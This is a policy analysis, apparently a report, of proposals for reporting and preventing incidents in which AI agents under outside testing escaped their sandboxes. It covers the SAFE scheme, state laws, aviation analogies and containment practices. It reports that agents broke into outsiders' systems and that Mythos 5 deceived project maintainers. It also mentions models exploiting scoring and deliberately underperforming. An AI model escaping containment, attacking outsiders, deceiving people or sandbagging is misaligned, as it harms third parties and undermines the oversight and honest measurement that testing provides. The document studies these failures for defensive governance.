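The senator also requested complete transcripts of the relevant runs, which goes well beyond anything in the state laws. But a letter from one senator is not a subpoena, so Meta had no legal obligation to reply, and any reply could have stayed private.

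### Confidential reports and public accounts

A developer can comply with all these AI laws without the public hearing about an incident. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The authorities may share the reports with other parts of government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. California must publish an annual summary from 2027 and Illinois from 2029, but both will combine the reports and remove names. The summer's break-ins probably did not meet the definition, so they may not appear in the summaries either.

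The reports can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. A developer doesn't have to name the tester, describe the safeguards it had switched off or say whether it has told the affected party. The AI laws also don't require the developer to tell the affected party.

Confidentiality lets a developer tell a regulator about an unfixed flaw or name an affected company without exposing either publicly, but it also makes the regulator's work hard to check. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay".

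Companies decide whether to publish an account of an incident, but some laws restrict what they can say in one. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Honest mistakes are exempt if the statement was reasonable at the time, which would probably protect an early explanation that was later withdrawn, such as Anthropic's. The rule doesn't cover testers, so it didn't apply to what Irregular wrote about its customers.

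## Proposals for a common incident-reporting scheme

Few if any of the summer's break-ins clearly fell under an AI reporting law, and those laws imposed no duties on testers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, released a draft of a voluntary scheme open to both developers and testers on 4 August 2026, the day AISI and OpenAI published their accounts. Members of the scheme, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would confidentially report incidents involving AI agents to an independent body, which would look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them.

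### What SAFE members would report

The draft came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition the chipmaker Nvidia had launched a week earlier. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. Hugging Face had just been the victim of an incident, but none of the five had built a model that caused one.

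Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. An AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. An event can qualify without injuring anyone, so every break-in from Irregular's environments would have counted, including the three that Google decided not to disclose.

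AISI's worst run is a harder case because much of what Mythos 5 did was lie to a project's maintainers, and the list covers systems and data but doesn't mention people. AISI could still have reported the run as a near miss, or because the agent briefly had access to a stranger's test machine. If the model had only deceived people, the grounds for reporting would have been weaker. Adding deception of outsiders to the list would close this gap.

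Under the draft, a model's belief that its environment was simulated may explain an incident but "does not remove the duty to report it." This rule, which closely fits the summer's tests, lets a developer report an incident first and argue about the model's reasoning later.

After an incident, members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents, adds human interventions to this list. In an outside test, the developer and the tester would each have to preserve their part of the record. SAFE's reviews would also cover the whole set-up, including the model, its safeguards, the test environment, the monitoring and any suppliers. This scope suits tests that several organisations run together.

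The draft calls for independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. If that works, a company involved in an incident could not veto the conclusions about it. But the Linux Foundation also promises that SAFE will respect existing contracts. A tester that has signed a strict confidentiality agreement might therefore need the developer's permission to file a report, unless the two had already agreed on an exception.

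### The deadlines applied to Anthropic's July incidents

Anthropic's three incidents are a good test of SAFE's five deadlines because the company published most of the relevant dates. The table counts from Friday 24 July, when Anthropic identified the incidents.

| Step | SAFE deadline | Date due | What Anthropic did | Effect of SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | No fixed date | Contacted them on 27 July and reached two of three | Up to three days earlier |
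| Tell exposed customers | 72 hours | 27 July | Not known | Unclear |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 30 July | No such body existed | A new step |
| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days, when appropriate | 23 August | Published on 30 July | None; 24 days early |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 22 October | Published an update on 31 August | None; 52 days early |

The only time SAFE would clearly have saved is the weekend before Anthropic contacted the affected companies, and even that depends on what "as soon as possible" means in the scheme. The confidential report would have been due on the day Anthropic published its account. SAFE's deadlines, like those in state law, would not have shortened the months before discovery.

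The 72-hour deadline is poorly suited to outside tests. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a deadline for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of data, which makes sense when a company loses its own customers' records. In the name-clash case, the exposed people were users of the affected company. That company probably heard about the break-in on 27 July at the earliest, when the 72 hours were already running out.

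SAFE would have made more difference to Google, which learned of its incidents at the end of July. A confidential report would have been due in the first week of August, so somebody other than Google, its contractor and the affected companies would have known about the break-ins. A public report would have been due around the end of August, almost three weeks before Google confirmed the story. But members only have to publish "when appropriate", and Google had already decided that publishing wasn't necessary. The draft also makes publication subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, among which a company that wanted to stay silent could probably find a reason.

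### Still a draft, and without the main developers

SAFE began as a request for comments, meaning anyone could propose changes. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described it that way in a copy from early September. The alliance does not seem to have announced an adopted or revised version since then, so no company is yet bound by the deadlines.

The alliance has grown quickly since its July launch. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported more than 120 member organisations on 4 August, when Amazon and Visa joined. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are also members, according to The Stack. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined in September. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that Google was not a member at the launch. Neither NVIDIA's post nor the incomplete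 list of 21 founding members in w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) mentions Meta, Irregular or METR.

The developers whose models caused the summer's incidents are therefore largely missing, for a reason that has little to do with incident reporting. The alliance promotes open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had not joined because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all models. A company could hold that view and still want a shared system for reporting incidents. Such a company could join SAFE more easily if membership did not also look like support for the alliance's position on open models.

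Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September. This may help, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies SAFE would need to recruit.

Meanwhile, in mid-September, OpenAI released its own promised framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company's own framework can make its disclosures more regular, but it can't oblige a contractor to warn that company's competitors.

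### Aviation's reporting system

SAFE's supporters compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers in the United States report safety problems confidentially. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) call the aviation system the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a body that isn't a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had NASA run the system. Unlike the FAA, NASA can't punish pilots, so it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability.

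According to TinyFish, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than a million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA removes identifying details before a report enters the database, and TinyFish says reporters also get proof of filing. If the FAA later pursues a violation, someone who reported it can usually avoid the penalty.

The immunity covers only the regulator's penalties and does not stop an injured person from suing. US aviation rules also exclude accidents and criminal offences from the programme. Most of the 2026 break-ins did harm, so they are more like accidents than the mistakes pilots report to NASA. A closer equivalent to those mistakes would be an engineer noticing that a test environment was online before any model had used the connection.

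Nvidia's comparison of SAFE to aviation safety systems blurs the distinction between incident reporting and accident investigation. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the company, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's system. He also compared the software around an agent, which can see everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA's system relies mainly on people's written reports. Flight recorders are central to accident investigations, which a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, conducts in the United States. The Board has no regulatory power either, and it lets outside parties take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate with it partly because they gain access to information about the incident.

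SAFE would collect both confidential reports, as NASA does, and detailed evidence, as accident investigators do. The evidence would make confidentiality harder to protect. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a short account of a missed instruction, any of thousands of pilots could have written it. A transcript of an advanced model attacking a company would narrow the possible developers to a handful, and anyone in the industry might recognise the contractor from its test environment.

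### Could the evidence end up in court?

TinyFish argues that SAFE adopts aviation's duties without its protections. It points out that the draft provides no independent holder for the data, no immunity from enforcement and no legal safe harbour (a rule protecting people from punishment for reporting). The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Someone suing a developer could therefore demand the evidence preserved for SAFE, and a developer that expected this would have a reason not to join, or to report as little as possible. The Frontier Model Forum had warned of the same effect.

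The alliance is relying on the habits of the security industry, where companies already exchange information about threats. But it is much easier for a company to share information about a criminal group's attack than to admit that its own model carried one out. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios that "there's been very little pushback," which isn't very reassuring because the companies with the most incidents to report had not joined.

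A better answer to the critics is that the evidence exists with or without SAFE. Anthropic had transcripts of its incidents long before anyone proposed the scheme. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant records, and deleting them could make its position worse. But SAFE adds a written report, produced within four business days, when the company may still misunderstand what happened. A claimant could later quote mistakes in that report against the company.

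A narrow legal protection would deal with that by keeping the report out of court while leaving the underlying transcripts and logs available to claimants. American law already does something similar for the National Transportation Safety Board, whose accident reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages. The alliance can't create such a protection itself, so it would need legislators to act.

Broader immunity would be harder to justify. A pilot who escapes a fine after an honest mistake has usually caused no losses, whereas a company may have real losses if a model copies and partly deletes its database. The draft lets such a company keep its legal rights, which the company would see as one of the draft's better features.

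The criticism that the data lacks an independent holder is easier to address. The Linux Foundation does not compete with AI developers and cannot fine them, so it is a more plausible custodian than Nvidia. But it was a founding member of the alliance and helped write the draft. Even with the foundation as custodian, SAFE would still need staff who could keep one member's evidence from the others.

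### Seven choices for any reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, dams and healthcare, and identified seven choices that shape any reporting system. The table goes through these choices for SAFE to show which ones it has left undecided.

| Choice | SAFE's draft | Unsettled for outside tests |
|---|---|---|
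| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Where affected parties go for redress |
| Who reports, and to whom | Members, to the exchange | Whether the developer, the tester or both must report |
| Type: safety, security or rights | "AI security incidents" | Whether deceiving a person counts |
| How far the risk has developed | Harm and certain near misses | Whether a fault that no model has used counts |
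| Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary to join | How to reach developers that stay out |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | How to hide it among so few companies |
| What happens afterwards | Analysis, advice, sometimes a public report | Who decides when publication is appropriate |

The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two usually need opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a country with both goals may need more than one system. For outside tests, this could mean a legal duty to report break-ins to a regulator and a separate confidential channel for faults that have not yet hurt anyone. SAFE tries to serve both goals in one scheme, which may be why its critics want more protection and its deadlines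 still allow so much nondisclosure.

Wei and Heim use "security" for protecting AI systems from outsiders and "safety" for protecting outsiders from AI systems. By these definitions, a model breaking into a stranger's website, as happened in the summer, is a safety incident even though it involves hacking. The distinction affects how much to share, because Wei and Heim warn that details of security weaknesses can help attackers but consider information about safety hazards critical to learning. Once somebody has closed the connection, a report that a test environment was online by mistake is mostly information about a safety hazard.

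Pesticide incident reporting is a useful model here. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies all report incidents, because each sees a different part of the harm. Knowledge of an outside test is similarly split among the developer, the tester, the affected party and sometimes a bystander, such as the person who tested the harmful code in AISI's case. A scheme that accepts reports only from its members would miss reports from some of these parties.

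Public databases already accept reports from anyone, but Wei and Heim find that these databases lack industry support and often lack the detail needed to learn from incidents. For example, the OECD's AI-generated entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says that the incidents led to a "temporary halt in AI training". Anthropic had described pausing only its higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for several weeks. An engineer at another company would also learn very little from the entry about which checks had failed.

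### Reporting flaws before they cause incidents

Other researchers propose reporting flaws, which they define broadly enough to include weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, their 2025 paper, recommends three practices from software security: outside evaluators should file standard flaw reports, developers should run programmes to receive them, and developers should protect evaluators who act in good faith. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* and describe a further proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company the flaw affects. They write that researchers currently often tell just one developer, or nobody.

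Such a centre would have helped during the summer's tests in cases where the finder did not know whom to warn. In the name-clash case, for instance, a coordinator could have asked every developer whether its models had left the odd accounts that Opus 4.7 found. Irregular needed less of this help because it already knew whom to warn.

The proposed legal protection would give testers limited cover. A developer can promise not to sue a tester that reports a flaw in its model, but a company that the model attacked during the test could still sue. The promise would be more useful to a contractor that wanted to warn other clients but feared breaking its confidentiality agreement, provided that the promise covered faults in the test as well as flaws in the model.

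Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built a reporting form along these lines, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and the number of questions ranged from seven to 53. Their own form has six required questions and lets someone send the same report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It can also produce a report without storing or sending it, which would suit a tester that has to consult its lawyers first.

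OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all collaborated on FLARE-AI, which gives it one advantage over SAFE. But it is designed for deployed systems, and many outside tests involve models that the developer has not released. The information that developers most wanted from the form, such as the model's version and how the user accessed it, would not be enough to explain a test that went wrong. A version for outside tests would also have to record who built the environment, which other developers had used it, whether it was online and what the prompt permitted.

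Neither the form nor the plan for the centre specifies who should contact the affected party. SAFE's timeline assigns that duty to its members but doesn't specify whether the developer or the tester should do it. However, the alliance's website describes SAFE itself as promptly informing affected parties. In cases like the name clash, SAFE could combine several developers' reports into one list for the owner of the affected website. The final text could make SAFE responsible for that list while requiring whoever discovers a break-in to warn the owner at once.

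## Forums for agreeing how tests should be run

SAFE would mostly come into play after something had gone wrong. The summer's break-ins began with decisions that people made before any model started work, such as leaving a connection open or writing a prompt without limits. Developers and testers need to agree on at least six matters:

- when a test may have internet access, and who approves it
- how someone checks that the environment is isolated before a run, and who sees the result
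- what the prompt tells the model about its targets and limits
- who watches the run live, and what they can see
- what ends a run
- whom to call when a model attacks an outsider, and who makes the call.

Since August, several organisations have published their own views on how tests should be run. The table compares the terms Anthropic set for its testers, the lessons AISI drew from its incident, and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA.

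| Matter | Anthropic's terms | AISI's August lessons | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default | On only if staff can justify it | Limited to a list of approved sites where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| Checking isolation | Tester checks before every evaluation and stages a trial escape | Sandbox fitted to the design of the test | People and AI systems attack the controls before use |
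| Scope in the prompt | Targets, permitted actions, network limits | Extra checks that the task is correctly specified and solvable | Task scope, restrictions, rules of engagement |
| Live monitoring | A monitor that knows the scope | Monitoring built for the test | Monitoring for unexpected activity |
| Ending a run | Automatic when the model leaves the scope | Monitor can block out-of-scope actions | Planned responses to defined scenarios, enforced automatically |
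| Whom to call | "A person", not specified | Not covered | Separate practices for affected parties, government and the public |

These answers are similar but differ in detail. A tester following Anthropic's terms would normally run tests offline, while the American guidance would allow a filtered connection. A contractor whose clients followed different rules would have to build two versions of the same test, and nobody could fairly compare the results.

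### Realism against containment

Internet access is the hardest of the six to settle because cutting it off can make a test less informative. If a test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release the model with too little protection, and the harm could spread much further than one badly secured website.

AISI had been moving towards more realistic tests for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, but found them too simple and unrealistic. They also poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker would face. AISI therefore built its own ranges, with realistic networks and defensive tools. The same reasoning led it to give the model internet access, which a human attacker would have.

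A test's set-up can change its result. When AISI raised a model's budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). That experiment did not test the effect of internet access. AISI's account of its July incident gives no figure for how much open internet access adds to a score, so it is hard to judge whether the extra information it provides is worth the risk.

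Containment has become more important because models are better at finding ways out. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' view that ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the most capable models, and that tests may need a fully isolated environment. Under the American guidance, organisations should similarly expect that agents will often find and exploit set-up errors.

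Running fewer tests with open access would probably still be risky. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. At that rate, ten runs would have roughly a 90% chance of including at least one with unsanctioned actions. This is only a rough estimate, because AISI's runs were not independent and some had faulty prompts.

Complete isolation is also difficult for an outsider to achieve, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and the test environment has to connect to them. The developer could remove that connection only by handing over the model's weights or bringing the tester onto its premises. Anthropic's terms allow only this connection, which is probably as close to full isolation as most outside tests will get.

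An open internet connection can also spoil the measurement, which reduces the conflict. OpenAI warns in its playbook that a model able to browse may find the answers to a test online. In AISI's evaluation, some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left on the internet, so their runs no longer measured what each could do alone.

A model that needs to download tools and look things up could use copies of software libraries and web pages inside the test environment. This is safer than giving it access to a list of approved sites, which might well include GitHub and PyPI because both are ordinary places to download tools. Mythos 5's worst conduct in AISI's test took place on GitHub, and its harmful package in Irregular's test went onto PyPI. A gateway would have to let the model download from such sites while stopping it from uploading files, opening accounts or sending messages.

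Some tests may still need a live internet connection. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice on using limited resources from France's national AI evaluation institute, which recommends first working out what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. Requests for internet access could be decided in the same way. If a developer would apply the same safeguards whether the model scored 60% offline or 70% online, there is no good reason to connect it.

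### The promised meeting and white paper

In its August post, OpenAI promised to convene national AI institutes, independent evaluators, other labs and other groups "in the coming weeks" to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests. Seventeen weeks later, neither OpenAI nor any likely participant appeared to have published an account of such a meeting. If it took place privately, the public doesn't know who attended or what they agreed, and testers who were not invited can't use the results.

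In the same post, OpenAI announced that Irregular was developing a white paper on containment and running cyber tests securely, and that OpenAI planned to take part. The paper did not appear to be public by early December either, so there are no published recommendations from Irregular to compare with those of Anthropic or the governments.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular could explain, as the other organisations can't, why nobody noticed the fault for months and which check would have revealed it. Other testers would learn more from that than from the repair, which was evidently quick once Irregular knew what to fix. But a paper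 by a contractor with help from its customer would still need outside review before anyone treated it as a standard.

A shared checklist would give every developer the same questions to ask a contractor, and a government tester could use it to check its own work. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were largely one problem at one supplier, which may lead some people to doubt that the industry needs a common standard. On that view, the developers mainly need to manage their supplier better, but that would not have helped AISI, which ran its own test.

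### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's playbook shows developers' views before the summer on what good practice should cover. The company published it on 29 May, about three days after one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission.

The playbook is mostly about whether readers can believe a test result. It recommends that testers state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing several models or checking how well safeguards resist attack. It also recommends that they describe the harness, budget, available tools and safeguards in place.

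They should then look for problems that distort the score. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse to answer, already know the answers or deliberately do badly. For instance, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting the test.

The playbook does not cover isolating the test environment, stopping a run or notifying anyone of an incident. The closest it comes is a footnote about how set-ups for longer tasks may change the kinds of unintended behaviour that testers need to monitor. A report that followed the playbook would probably disclose that a model had internet access, because that counts as a tool, but would not have to disclose whether the access was intentional or whether anyone had checked.

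Following the playbook could increase the risk. OpenAI calls it a "measurement failure" when an avoidable weakness in the set-up hides what a model can do, and advises testers to provide the tools that a capable user would have. This advice is sound for measuring ability, but it gives testers a reason to remove restrictions and includes no guidance on what should replace them.

But some of the playbook's checks would also prevent incidents. OpenAI asks testers to look for impossible tasks, which make a model's score misleadingly low. That check might have caught AISI's faulty prompt. OpenAI could extend the playbook by asking testers to record how they verified isolation, what would have ended a run, and whether the model had acted outside its scope.

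### Where an agreement could be made

Five bodies could plausibly host an agreement, including three already mentioned: the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Evaluator Forum and the US government's CAISI. The October guidance lists among its authors NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Appia Foundation plans to write specifications for assessing AI systems. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation hosts it.

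| Body | Members | Remit | Most relevant output | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Safety and security of the most advanced models | Reports on outside assessments and agent security | None over testers |
| International network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | The science of testing AI | First best-practice guidance, 2026 | Guidance only |
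| AI Evaluator Forum | Independent testers | Independent evaluation | The AEF-1 standard | Only over testers that adopt it |
| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and other founders | Turning standards into criteria that assessors can check | Specifications, still planned | None, though customers could require compliance |
| CAISI | US government body | Testing and standards | October guidance, with NSA and CISA | Voluntary |

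The Frontier Model Forum includes the right developers and has some experience of getting them to cooperate. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its June testimony to Congress, it pointed to its information-sharing mechanism and more than $10 million in funding for security research and evaluations. But no title in its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July, is specifically about running outside cyber tests safely.

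The Forum recently proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates them by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Test incidents lack a comparable scale, and the American guidance lists severity scores as a subject for future work. The Forum could help write a scale for test incidents, but testers are not members, so they would need another way to take part.

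The international network has a better mix of experience, because some of its members test models and none sells them. Its first guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, running tests, and keeping logs. It does not cover containment. The network completed the guidance around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, so it could hardly have considered the disclosures that followed. It plans further work on agents, which would be a natural place to add rules for isolating agents during tests.

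Testers could start with the AI Evaluator Forum, since they know best how long a proper check takes and what it costs. They have already agreed on common terms there in AEF-1, though these cover a tester's independence, not the safety of the test. The Forum cannot make developers accept what its members decide.

Appia would be more useful later, once there are agreed requirements to check. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia's specifications should let third parties check whether companies conform to standards. For example, an assessor could easily check a requirement such as "The tester confirmed that the environment was offline within an hour of the first run."

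CAISI and its partners have the most complete guidance so far. It sets out ten practices, from preparing for incidents to reporting them publicly. But it is voluntary, as is the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Testers in other countries may also be reluctant to treat American guidance as a common standard unless they have helped revise it.

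AISI has published the plan that comes closest to OpenAI's August promise. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it proposes to work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. The plan covers the development of advanced models in general, so outside testing could easily get too little attention.

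None of these bodies can compel both developers and testers to comply, but contracts can, and they already govern what testers may publish. The most practical approach is probably for government institutes to revise the American text with developers and testers, who would then put the result into their contracts. A developer could then stop a test that broke the rules, and a tester could refuse to start one without the agreed checks. Affected parties usually could not enforce such a contract because they haven't signed it, which is a good reason to publish the rules.

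### Can the participants write fair rules?

Developers belong in these forums because they supply the model, but they have an interest in rules that leave the work to testers, as Anthropic's terms mostly do. One safeguard is to check whether the rules also place duties on developers. Fair rules would require developers to allow enough time for an isolation check, look at the evidence before supplying a model with reduced safeguards, and warn all their testers when they halt tests over a safety problem.

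Testers may find it hard to insist on such rules, because they depend on developers for access and often for income. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that even AISI's practice of testing models before release has come under threat. Testers can reduce the pressure by negotiating together, since a developer can drop one contractor more easily than all of them. Legislation could help government testers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A legal right of access would let AISI argue for rules that developers dislike without risking its next test, but it would not help private testers such as Irregular.

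Government institutes can have serious incidents too, as AISI did. AISI has since strengthened its controls with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

AISI's experience also shows that written guidance is not enough. By the time of the incident, AISI had released an Engineering Playbook that covers matching containment to the risk of the work. AISI says it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but the July test still went ahead with open access. An agreement therefore needs to name someone outside the test team to check the set-up. Members of the international network could do this for one another, so they wouldn't have to rely on developers to inspect government tests.

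### Antitrust law

Competition law limits what rival developers can agree on. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

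Unlike an agreement to slow development, an agreement to keep test environments offline doesn't fix prices or limit what companies may sell. American courts generally weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against any harm to competition. Talks about testing could still move on to legally riskier subjects, so developers should not agree to delay their releases together, exchange results from unreleased models, or collectively stop buying from Irregular. Testers face a similar risk if they jointly refuse to work for a developer that rejects their terms, which limits how much pressure they can apply by negotiating together.

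Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on outside tests could be short. It would need to confirm that competitors may agree on how to check that a test environment is isolated and when to end a run, and that a contractor may warn all of them about a faulty environment.
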